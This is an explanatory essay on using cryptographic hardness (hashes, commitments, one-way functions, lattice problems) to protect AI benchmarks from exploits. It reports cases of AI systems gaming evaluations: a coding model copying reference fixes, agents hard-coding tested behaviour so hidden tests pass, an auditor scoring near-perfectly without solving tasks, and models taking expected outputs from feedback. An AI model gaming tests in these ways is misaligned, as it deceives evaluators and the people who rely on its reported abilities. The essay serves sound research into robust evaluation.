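# Cryptographic hardness as protection against exploits in AI evaluation: what it secures and what it leaves open

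## What it means to exploit a test, and the cryptography used to prevent it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Companies use the scores to decide which system to deploy and where to focus the next round of training, so a misleading score leads to bad decisions. An exploit is a way to score well on a test without the ability or behaviour it was designed to measure. Some exploits depend on obtaining a secret, usually the list of correct answers. Cryptography deals with keeping secrets and working out how hard they would be to uncover, so test designers have begun to borrow its methods.

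### One question, four exploits

Suppose a test has one question: how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 7, but not by both? The answer is 381. The answer key, which the evaluator judges submissions against, is a file containing that number. The grader, which accepts or rejects submissions, is a short program that looks for "381" anywhere in the text it receives. The intended solution, which the designers want to reward, is to add the number of multiples of 3 (333) to the number of multiples of 7 (142), then subtract twice the number of multiples of 21 (47). There are four ways for a system to get full marks without doing this calculation.

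1. It obtains the key. The file sits in a folder that the system can read, or somebody has posted question and answer on a website.
2. It guesses against the grader. There are about a thousand candidates, and a grader that allows unlimited attempts will sooner or later accept one.
3. It learns the key from repeated scores. Suppose the grader deducts one point for each unit of error. A first submission of 0 loses 381 points, and the second submission is correct.
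4. It satisfies a grader that checks the wrong thing. A submission that lists every number from 0 to 1,000 contains "381".

The answer key is often trivial to obtain. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the flaws of agent benchmarks (tests in which an AI system acts on a computer over many steps) into eight classes, one of which is shipping the answers with the test. They describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the code's version history, which contained the reference fixes. Systems with web access can also find answers online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the term "explicit answer leakage" for a search that returns the question together with its correct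 answer, so that the system only has to copy it.

How well guessing works depends on the answer format. Of the 445 language model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 40.0% included multiple-choice questions, 38.5% included questions with answers limited to a few words, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer. On four-option questions, blind guessing scores 25% on average, a known baseline that designers can subtract. Guessing is a bigger problem when the guesser can check each candidate answer privately before submitting one, which a carelessly published hash of the answer (explained below) makes possible.

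Feedback can leak a test's answers even when the file that holds them is secure. One of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a model three attempts at a programming problem. After each attempt, the model sees its program's output next to the output that each test expected. One of the expected outputs is wrong, so a program that passes every test has almost certainly taken that value from the feedback. With easy problems, this setting produced some of the highest exploit rates of the eight. Total scores alone reveal less, but they still reveal some information. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a sealed examination of language models, describes teams that try many variants in private and submit only the best, which can distort a leaderboard even when nobody has seen the answers.

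The last item on the list has little to do with secrecy. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. The specification gap is the difference between what the grader accepts and what the designers intended.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show how wide that gap can be while the key stays secret. They asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable software library, and scored the results with 222 tests whose source code the agents never saw. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones passed. Eleven of those 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests, but in seven of the eleven, at least one major part of the library was missing or unused because the agent had written the tested behaviour straight into the demonstration page through which the tests ran. When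 the researchers disabled the library's column-resizing code in one of these runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Disabling that code in a sound library made 12 of the 29 fail. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents scored lower, from 148 to 189, but built real libraries.

Two agents and three runs per condition are enough to show that a hidden key doesn't rule out the behaviour, but too few to show how common it is. Wang and colleagues audited the benchmarks themselves and found the problem widespread. Their automated auditor, BenchJack, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task, by using leaked answers and exploiting graders that relied on the wrong evidence.

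### Making the shortcut cost more than the work

Cryptographic protection aims to make every shortcut take more computing than the intended solution. If the sum takes a minute and stealing the answer takes a thousand years of computing, a correct submission is good evidence that somebody did the sum. Test designers can hardly establish on their own that every shortcut is this hard, since people keep finding new ones. But they can tie a shortcut to a problem that cryptographers have tried and failed to solve for decades, so that anyone who finds the shortcut has also solved that problem. This doesn't help with shortcuts that involve no secret. If the toy test's grader accepts a list of every number, submitting that list works just as easily after the answer file is encrypted.

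The basic object is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on randomly chosen inputs. The usual candidate is the multiplication of two primes. Anyone can multiply 1,931 by 3,571 and get 6,895,601. Recovering the factors from the product takes longer, and for well-chosen primes with hundreds of digits, nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer do it in reasonable time. The definition specifies randomly chosen inputs because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in most others.

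Some one-way functions have a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes them easy to invert. One example is squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Finding a square root from that remainder is as hard as factoring the product, except for someone who knows the two primes. Trapdoors appeal to test designers because whoever sets the puzzle can fill in the answer key with little computation, while everyone else has to work for the answers.

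A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same output. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from an output to an input, or to find two inputs with the same output. In an example from a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff post, the phone number 123-456-7890 becomes a 32-character string that begins 2813448c and looks nothing like a phone number.

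A hash often doesn't hide its input, as Ed Felten, then the FTC's chief technologist, explained in the FTC post *Does Hashing Make Data "Anonymous"?* (2012). His example was the nine-digit American Social Security number. An analyst who has the hash of one can find the number without reversing the function, by hashing all one billion possibilities and seeing which result matches. Felten reckoned a laptop could do this in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee, and the later FTC post gives the time as seconds. The toy test is even easier to attack, because hashing a thousand candidates takes no noticeable time.

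Cryptographers measure this weakness with min-entropy, which expresses in bits how hard a value is to guess. If a value has h bits of min-entropy, the best single guess is right with probability 2^-h. A question with four equally likely answers has 2 bits, and a random nine-digit number has just under 30. Min-entropy depends on the probability of the best guess, not the number of options, so a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" nine times in ten has only about 0.15 bits. Knowing more about a question can also lower the min-entropy of its answer. The answer to the divisibility question has about 10 bits for someone who knows only that it lies between 0 and 1,000, but fewer than 9 for someone who notices that it can't exceed 333 + 142 = 475. Hashing an answer does not increase its min-entropy.

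One familiar remedy is a salt, a random string added to the input before hashing. If a website stores the hash of a password together with the salt "x7Qp", an attacker can't use a table of hashes precomputed for unsalted passwords. But the salt is ordinarily stored in readable form next to the hash. In the comments under Felten's post, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected that a public salt only rules out advance computation, because an attacker who can read it can add it to each of the billion candidates. Felten agreed that he had used the wrong word, and that the protection has to come from a random value the attacker doesn't have.

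Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. An evaluator can post an encrypted file of questions online, and nobody can read it without the key. How much protection this gives depends on who has the key. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of quality criteria for benchmarks, lists as good practice encrypting the test files and then publishing the key. The aim is only to keep the questions out of the text that companies collect automatically from the web for training, since anyone who wants to read them can use the key. Stopping a determined reader requires a secret key, and that protection ends once the key leaks, as the survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes.

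### Sealing an answer and opening it later

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the answers, but it does little to reassure a test-taker who suspects the evaluator. Cryptographers address that suspicion with a commitment, a published value that fixes a message but keeps it hidden until its author reveals it. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, notes for a Stanford course, compares a commitment to a locked opaque box. The receiver can't see what is inside (hiding), and the sender can't change it after handing the box over (binding).

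A hash function is enough to build one. For the toy test the procedure runs as follows.

1. The evaluator takes the answer, 381, and draws a long random string r, which stays secret for now.
2. The evaluator computes c = H(381, r), where H is the hash function, and publishes c together with the question.
3. Test-takers send in their submissions until the deadline.
4. The evaluator opens the commitment by publishing 381 and r.
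5. Anyone can now compute H(381, r), check that the result equals c, and grade the submissions independently.

The hash input includes a random string, r, because the answer is short. According to lecture notes from Stanford University, H(m), the hash of the message alone, would not count as a commitment because the message may have too little entropy. Anyone could hash the numbers from 0 to 1,000 and find the one that matches c before the deadline. With r in the input, they would have to guess r as well.

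Rotem makes this exact with a game in which an attacker names two messages, receives a commitment to one of them chosen by coin toss, and has to say which it is. Blind guessing wins half the time. If r has λ bits and the attacker can compute the hash function H q times, the chance of winning is at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q). The bound assumes that H behaves like a table of random entries. Unless one of the attacker's trial inputs contains the right r, the commitment is a random string unrelated to either message, so the attacker can only guess. Each trial has a chance of roughly 1 in 2^λ of containing the right r. If r has 128 bits and the attacker makes 2^80 trials, which would take a machine computing a trillion hashes a second about 38,000 years, the attacker's advantage over a coin toss is about 2^-48, or less than 4 in a quadrillion.

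Binding prevents the evaluator from switching the answer after committing to it. Suppose the evaluator reads the submissions and wants to change the answer to 380 because a favoured company's system gave that answer. The evaluator would need another random string s for which H(380, s) equals the published c. Finding two different inputs with the same hash is called finding a collision. Any pair of trials might collide, so the probability of success grows with the square of the number of trials. Rotem's bound on this probability is (q² + 1)/2^n for q trials and an output of n bits. Binding therefore needs a longer output than one might expect. At 128 bits, the bound reaches 1 after 2^64 trials, so it no longer guarantees anything. At 256 bits, the bound after 2^80 trials is about 2^-96.

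Evaluators have practical reasons to accept this restraint. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing models on private benchmarks, considers an owner who shows an auditor a good dataset and then scores a model on a poor one. The switch fails if the owner must commit to the dataset beforehand and prove that the model was scored on it. The *LLM Olympiad* proposal has the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted task archive, so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered it. A commitment can also bind the party being tested. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that commits to the model it submitted for audit and so can't quietly serve its customers a different one.

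A commitment doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If an evaluator seals 382 by mistake, everyone is bound to 382. The scheme also doesn't force the evaluator to open the commitment, although everyone would see a refusal. Opening it makes the answer public, so the question can't be reused.

### What "provably expensive" means

The figures above are conditional guarantees. When cryptographers call an attack provably hard, they mean that if some named problem is as hard as everyone believes, then any attacker with a stated amount of computation succeeds with at most a stated probability. The proof shows that this limit follows from the problem's hardness, but the hardness itself remains an assumption.

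The link between the two is a reduction, a proof that turns any successful attack into an algorithm for the problem assumed to be hard. Rotem's notes give a short one for Torben Pedersen's commitment scheme. The scheme uses powers of a public number g, in a setting where multiplying is easy but nobody knows an efficient way to recover an exponent from a power. Recovering the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem. A second public number h is also a power of g, but nobody knows the exponent. To commit to x, one draws a random r and publishes g^r × h^x. A cheat who can open the same commitment both as x0 with r0 and as x1 with r1 can divide r0 − r1 by x1 − x0 to find that unknown exponent.

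For example, take g = 2 and h = 13, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Committing to 3 with r = 5 gives 16, and so does committing to 4 with r = 9. From these two openings, the cheat computes (5 − 9)/(4 − 3) = −4. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so −4 is equivalent to 7, and 2^7 does leave the remainder 13, which is h. The claim that the scheme is binding means only that, with numbers of realistic size, anyone who could open one commitment in two ways would have an efficient method for computing discrete logarithms, which mathematicians have looked for and not found.

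It would be better to prove the assumption as well, but no one can at present, because a proof that even one function is one-way would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A computer can check a proposed inverse of a one-way function by computing the function once, so if P equalled NP, it could also find inverses quickly, and one-way functions could not exist. Even if P and NP differ, one-way functions might not exist, because P versus NP concerns the hardest instances of a problem and cryptography needs random instances to be hard.

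The security of hash-based commitments has an even less rigorous justification. The bounds for H(m, r) assume a function whose every output is random, an idealisation called the random oracle model, but a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can read. Rotem acknowledges that moving from the model to a real function is heuristic, and that researchers have constructed artificial schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with any actual hash function. In his judgement, as of April 2023, no attack had broken a natural scheme with such a proof, and a hash function that turned out to be weak could be replaced without changing the design.

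An attacker's computing budget is separate from the hardness assumption, and estimates of it go out of date faster. Felten's coffee-break computation now takes seconds because computers got faster, not because the theory of hash functions advanced. A designer who seals answers for two weeks has to estimate what an attacker can compute in that time, while one who publishes hashes meant to last a decade also has to predict how hardware will improve.

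## The knapsack cipher: why a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in practice

In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a cipher based on subset sum (also called the knapsack problem), the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given target. Subset sum seemed a very safe basis because it is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for all its instances would give a fast method for every problem in NP. So if P and NP differ, no fast method solves every subset-sum problem. In 1982, Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute broke the cipher, which produced only an unusual and easy kind of subset-sum problem. His attack therefore had no bearing on whether P equals NP.

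### An easy problem in disguise

The problem is hard in general for long lists. Odlyzko, in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, puts the best general method he knew of at roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers, or about 10^15 for a list of 100. But it is easy at any length if the list is superincreasing, meaning that each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, as in 2, 3, 7, 14. Making 23 from this list requires the 14, because the other three numbers add up to only 12. The remaining 9 requires the 7 for the same reason, and the 2 completes the sum.

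Merkle and Hellman started from a superincreasing list and disguised it. A toy version works as follows.

1. The receiver chooses the private weights 2, 3, 7 and 14, a modulus of 31, which is larger than their total, and a multiplier of 12.
2. She multiplies each private weight by 12 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31. This gives 24, 5, 22 and 13, which she publishes.
3. To send her the message 1011, somebody adds the first, third and fourth public weights and transmits the total, 59.
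4. She multiplies 59 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 12 because 12 × 13 = 156 leaves a remainder of 1. The product is 767, and dividing it by 31 leaves 23.
5. She solves the easy problem, 23 = 2 + 7 + 14, and reads off 1011.

An eavesdropper sees only 24, 5, 22, 13 and 59, which look like an ordinary subset-sum problem. The private weights, the modulus and the multiplier are the trapdoor. Real keys had about 100 weights of about 200 bits each, and Odlyzko estimated that the cipher could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its factoring-based rival. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break it. Shamir collected the money, according to Gina Kolata's 1982 report for *Science* (posted online by a reader as *Knapsack Code Broken*).

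### How Shamir found a working key

The disguise leaves a trace, even in the toy example. The receiver decrypts by multiplying by 13 and taking the remainder after dividing by 31. For the public weight 24, this gives 24 × 13 = 312 = 10 × 31 + 2, where the remainder 2 is the private weight. Dividing through by 24 × 31 shows that the secret ratio 13/31 exceeds 10/24 by only 2/(24 × 31), or about 0.003. The other public weights also give fractions just below 13/31, namely 2/5, 9/22 and 5/13. The fraction tends to be closer when the private weight is smaller. An attacker who finds the right numerators therefore learns the secret ratio approximately.

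The attacker needs only an approximation. For these public weights, any fraction strictly between 5/12 and 8/19 yields a working key. One such fraction is 18/43, which the receiver never used. The attacker multiplies the public weights by 18 and keeps the remainders after dividing by 43. This gives 2, 4, 9 and 19, another superincreasing list, with a total below 43. The same steps turn the intercepted 59 into 59 × 18 = 1,062, which leaves a remainder of 30. Since 30 = 2 + 9 + 19, the attacker reads the message as 1011.

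At full size, the hard part is finding the numerators. If the private weights range from about n bits to about 2n bits, the fractions for the five smallest agree to within about 2^(-3n). Odlyzko explains that numbers without hidden structure would hardly ever allow such close agreement, so the numerators that produce it are usually the right ones. Shamir found them with an algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra, which solves certain equations in whole numbers quickly as long as the number of unknowns stays fixed. The attacker doesn't know which public weights come from the five smallest private ones, but can try all of the roughly n^5 choices. Odlyzko soon noticed that for the recommended key sizes, continued fractions, a much simpler tool, would also find the numerators.

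Lagarias proved that a variant of the attack breaks at least a fraction 1 − c/n of keys, where c is a constant that depends on how efficiently the cipher transmits information. The share it fails to break shrinks as keys get longer. At the time, Hellman advised disguising the list several times over, but Ernest Brickell broke that version too within a few years.

NP-completeness concerns methods that must work on every possible list, but the cipher generates only lists that one multiplication can turn into a superincreasing one, so it was never relevant to these attacks. By a rough count, with 100 weights of 200 bits, fewer than one list in 2^3,000 could be a key. All of those lists could be easy to solve without making the general problem any easier. Shamir's own earlier memo, *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks*, had shown that under certain assumptions, finding the cipher's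 hidden trapdoors was as hard as solving general knapsack problems. Either those assumptions failed for real keys, or an attacker didn't need the original trapdoor.

### Attacks that ignore the trapdoor

A second family of attacks works regardless of how the designer built the list, so better disguises would not have been enough. Chor and Rivest (1985), in *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem*, considered this the most interesting feature of the attack by Jeffrey Lagarias and Odlyzko, because it meant the attack might work on any knapsack cipher.

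The attack uses a lattice, which is the set of points you get by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors. For the toy message, the vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0, −24), (0, 1, 0, 0, −5), (0, 0, 1, 0, −22), (0, 0, 0, 1, −13) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 59). Adding the first, third, fourth and fifth gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). The last entry is zero because 24 + 22 + 13 = 59, and the first four entries are the message. No other non-zero point in the lattice is this close to the origin, except its negative, (−1, 0, −1, −1, 0). So anyone who can find the shortest non-zero vector in the lattice can read the message.

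This works when the list has a low density, which is the number of weights divided by the length in bits of the largest one. Lagarias and Odlyzko proved that for most random lists with a density below 0.6463, the solution is the shortest vector. Brian LaMacchia (1993), in a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, reported that he and his colleagues had raised the limit to 0.9408. Merkle-Hellman keys, with 100 weights of 200 bits, have a density of about 0.5, below both limits. LaMacchia also pointed out that above a density of 1, two messages can encrypt to the same number. A designer who wants both unambiguous decryption and safety from this attack therefore has only the narrow range between 0.9408 and 1.

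These theorems do not give a fast attack, because nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest vector in every lattice. Attackers used an algorithm by László Lovász, which is only guaranteed to find a fairly short vector but found much shorter ones in practice. Odlyzko advised assuming that attackers could find the shortest one, which was sound for small lattices. In lattices with many hundreds of dimensions, finding very short vectors has stayed hard enough for cryptographers to base new ciphers on it.

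### Hardness on the questions a test actually asks

An evaluator who writes a program to generate test questions is in the same position as Merkle and Hellman. The questions may belong to an NP-complete family, but only the difficulty of the questions the program generates matters.

An evaluator might generate logic puzzles from 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem. Each puzzle has many yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables with a value for each, and a solution must match at least one of the three. To guarantee that a solution exists and to have an answer key, the generator first picks a random solution and then adds random clauses that agree with it. There are eight ways to assign values to the three variables in a clause, and the generator rejects only the one in which all three are wrong. Of the other seven, four give any particular variable its correct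 value and three give it the wrong one. A variable that appears in 700 clauses will therefore have its correct value in about 400 of them. A solver can score well by counting which value appears more often for each variable, without any of the logical search that the evaluator wanted to measure. This is an exploit by the definition used here, and it needs no access to the answer key.

The difference between the two kinds of hardness becomes clear when the definitions stand side by side.

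- Worst-case hardness: for every efficient algorithm A, there exists an instance x that A fails to solve.
- Average-case hardness over a distribution D: for every efficient algorithm A, the probability that A solves a random x from D is at most δ, for some small δ.

The full versions of both definitions let the instance size n grow, and "efficient" means quick in the sense used to define P. In the standard definition of a one-way function, given for instance in lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, the attacker receives f(x) for a random x and succeeds by finding any input that gives the same output. The attacker's chance of success must be negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power.

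In the worst-case definition, the hard instance may be different for each algorithm, so an algorithm can have rare failures and still solve nearly everything an evaluator would ask. No single instance is hard for every algorithm, because some algorithm just prints the correct answer. The same is true of any fixed list of questions. A program that stores the 500 answers to a 500-question benchmark is small and fast, and it scores 100%. A claim that every shortcut takes a lot of computation can therefore apply only to fresh questions from a stated distribution, or to questions whose answers the system has had no chance to store.

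### Professor Grouse sets a problem for Gauss

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, used a story about a teacher to explain what kinds of hardness might exist. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss is supposed to have embarrassed his teacher by adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. Impagliazzo imagines that the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer he can show the class. Whether he can get one depends on which of five possible worlds they live in, and nobody has ruled out any of the five.

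| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | Nothing: if Grouse can check an answer, Gauss can find it |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but random ones are easy | Search a long time for a problem that takes Gauss about as long to solve |
| Pessiland | Random instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Stump Gauss, but without knowing the answer himself |
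| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Stump Gauss and then present the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Agree on a problem and its answer with another pupil while Gauss listens, and still stump him |

In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. For Impagliazzo, "easy on average" really means that finding hard instances takes an amount of work comparable to solving them, up to a fixed power. An evaluator in Heuristica could not mass-produce hard questions, however many existed.

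Pessiland is the most instructive world for a test designer because hard questions are plentiful there, but nobody can produce them together with their answers. To see why, suppose an evaluator has a fast program that takes random bits r and outputs a problem and its answer. Let f(r) be the problem alone. If f is not one-way, an attacker who sees the problem can usually find some bits r′ that lead to it. Running the evaluator's program on r′ produces the same problem with an answer, so the problem was not hard to solve. Anyone who can quickly generate hard problems with known answers therefore already has a one-way function. Conversely, an evaluator who has a one-way function f can draw a random x, publish f(x) and ask for an input that produces it.

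So a designer who claims that no efficient program can solve the logic puzzles is claiming that the generator is a one-way function, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP and needs cryptographic evidence. Many benchmark designers claim only that today's AI systems find the questions difficult, which may not be true of the next generation. The argument also applies only to setters who work quickly. A mathematician who spends six months proving a theorem and then uses it as an exam question hasn't built a one-way function, because an attacker could repeat the work in the same time.

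*Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Computational Complexity, 2004) describes Pessiland as a world where hard problems are easy to create, but not with solutions attached. An evaluator there can still set hard questions by doing without an answer key, because a grader can check a proposed solution to an NP problem without already having one. But if every system fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the questions were too hard or had no solution.

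### From the worst case to the average case

For some problems, random instances are provably as hard as the hardest ones. The simplest example is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x from y = g^x. The Pedersen commitments described above rely on it. Anyone with a solver for random instances can use it on any given y by choosing a random r, giving the solver y × g^r = g^(x+r), and subtracting r from its answer.

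Because r is random, g^(x+r) is equally likely to be any power of g, whatever x was. Suppose g = 2 and y = 13, as before, with remainders after dividing by 23, and a solver that can't find the exponent for 13. With r = 6, the multiplier is 2^6, which leaves 18, and 13 × 18 = 234 leaves 4. The solver can find the exponent for 4, which is 2. Subtracting 6 gives −4, which is equivalent to 7, the exponent found earlier. A solver that succeeded on 1% of the powers would need about 100 attempts on average, and each answer can be checked by computing the power. So in a given setting, either nearly every exponent is hard to find or none is. Cryptographers call this property random self-reducibility.

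The difficulty of computing discrete logarithms depends on the setting. They are fairly easy to compute when the number of steps before the powers repeat has only moderately sized prime factors, and Chor and Rivest chose such a case so that their cipher's users could compute them. A careless choice of modulus can make every exponent easy to find.

In 1996, Miklós Ajtai of IBM proved a more far-reaching result for lattices. His puzzle resembles a knapsack whose weights are random columns of numbers, added modulo some q. The task is to find small whole-number multiples of the columns, not all zero, that add up to zero in every row. Ajtai showed that any efficient algorithm that solves a noticeable share of these puzzles could also be used to find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a corresponding dimension. His reduction starts with moderately short vectors of an arbitrary lattice and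 combines them at random until their positions, measured on a fine grid, look like uniformly random columns. It passes these columns to the puzzle solver, uses the resulting multiples to combine the original vectors into a shorter one, and repeats the process. Unlike Merkle-Hellman keys, Ajtai's puzzles don't depend on a disguise that might leave a trace. No efficient algorithm can solve a noticeable share of uniformly drawn puzzles unless the lattice problem is easy for every lattice.

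Ajtai's puzzle gives a one-way function. Learning with errors, a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005, also supports public-key encryption. Someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many equations about it, each slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and the equations use remainders after division by 17. The coefficients (2, 7) give 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves 7. An error of 1 changes the published result to 8. Without errors, two such equations would usually reveal the secret by school algebra. With errors and several hundred unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Regev proved that solving random instances would allow a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems in the worst case, and later work proved part of this result for ordinary computers.

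A variant of learning with errors underlies ML-KEM, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2024 as its main standard for agreeing on secret keys in a way that should resist quantum computers. The theorem supports ML-KEM's security only indirectly. ML-KEM uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, and its designers set the key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need, because the reduction is too loose to guarantee anything at practical sizes.

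### Why NP-completeness gives no such guarantee

A reduction from an NP-complete problem would be better still, because cryptography would then be safe as long as P and NP differ and randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently either. There is good evidence that the usual kind of reduction can't achieve this. According to Odlyzko, Gilles Brassard showed in 1979 that if breaking a cryptosystem of the relevant kind is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, then NP equals co-NP. Every instance of an NP problem that has no solution would then have a short proof that it has none, and few complexity theorists believe this.

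Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, proved a broader result about reductions that turn an algorithm that is right on most random instances into one that is right on all instances. Their theorem covers non-adaptive reductions, which choose all their queries to the algorithm before seeing any answer, as the one-line reduction for discrete logarithms does. If an NP-complete problem had such a reduction, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever harder problem classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists consider that very unlikely too.

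The idea behind such results comes from Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, who treated the simpler case in which each question looks like a random instance regardless of the original problem. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that a puzzle has no solution. The verifier runs the reduction many times and asks the prover which of the resulting random questions are solvable, with a solution to each of those. The prover can't pass off an unsolvable question as solvable, because the verifier checks the solutions. The prover could hide some solutions, but the verifier knows roughly what share of random questions has one and would notice if too many were missing. With correct answers to nearly all the questions, the verifier can complete the reduction and see that the original puzzle has no solution. So there would be short, checkable proofs of unsolvability for every problem in NP, given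 a little extra information for each puzzle size.

This argument does not apply to the lattice reductions, because they start from the task of finding approximately short vectors, with a margin of error at which the problem is probably not NP-complete. The theorem also does not cover adaptive reductions, which choose each question based on earlier answers. Ilango and Lombardi have more recently proposed a different way around the barrier. They use obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but reveals nothing useful about its internals, as a general-purpose route from worst-case to average-case hardness. Their approach requires worst-case assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, as well as the assumption that secure obfuscation is possible.

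### What an assumption is worth

Without a proof, people trust an assumption because capable people have tried and failed to break it, and a new attack can suddenly end that trust. In July 2022, NIST advanced a scheme called SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. SIKE's predecessor dated from 2011, and its security appeared to rest on the difficulty of finding a path between two elliptic curves, whose points can be added together like numbers. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that used a theorem in print since 1997 and recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed parameters in about an hour on a single processor core.

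SIKE failed for much the same reason as the knapsack cipher. For key exchange to work, each user had to publish a curve and where the secret path sent certain points. Castryck and Decru's attack depended on this extra information about the points. The underlying problem, in which only the curve is published, remains unbroken, but SIKE's users never generated instances of that problem.

AI systems now help look for such weaknesses. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme that was a candidate in a NIST competition. Experts had studied HAWK for more than two years. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to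 find a symmetry they had missed, and the researcher supervising it was not a specialist in lattice cryptography.

Aumasson (2026) writes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the attack reduced HAWK-512's security from its target of 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to 81. At 108 bits the attack would still be far from practical, but it works on HAWK-256, a deliberately weakened version. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how the attack recovered keys that could forge signatures for two challenge instances within hours on one server. Anyone can run the code and check the keys, so this part of the claim doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers have since confirmed the finding and withdrawn the scheme.

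The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), was most concerned that the attack used no new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green thinks few people have looked closely at most public-key cryptography, especially the newer lattice-based and code-based schemes, so years without a published attack are weaker evidence that these schemes are secure. Each scheme needs a mathematical structure neat enough to contain a trapdoor, and that neatness can also help an attacker.

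Symmetric ciphers and hash functions need no trapdoor, so their designers can make them as messy as they like. Anthropic's second result was an attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and the attack applies to only seven. It takes 2^89 operations and requires the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. Aumasson considers it more significant that the model found nothing stronger. One model's search can't show that no stronger attack exists, but it is some evidence, and it is consistent with people's failure to break AES in 25 years.

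Less established designs have done worse. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces the summary of CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that includes ciphers and hash functions, most of them entries in NIST competitions. Each of five leading models broke between 6 and 12 full-strength designs that had no known practical break. Hash functions are therefore not safe by default, and human researchers had already broken the collision resistance of two widely used ones, MD5 and SHA-1. SHA-256, the usual choice today, has no known practical attack at full strength.

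Quantum computers would widen the security gap between hash functions and the older public-key schemes. In 1994, Peter Shor found quantum algorithms that factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms efficiently. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2,048-bit number in under a week, though no machine of that size existed. The best general quantum method against a hash function, Lov Grover's algorithm, only reduces a search through 2^k possibilities to about 2^(k/2) steps. An evaluator who seals an answer with a random string can restore the security margin by making the string 256 bits long instead of 128.

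Sealing an answer requires only one-way functions, which exist even in the world Impagliazzo calls Minicrypt, and the security of an established hash function is one of the better-tested assumptions in cryptography. Puzzles that give the setter a trapdoor, such as time-lock puzzles, typically rely on the difficulty of factoring. Human mathematicians have failed to overcome that difficulty in decades of trying, but a large quantum computer would.

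## Defining an exploit as a game with an adversary

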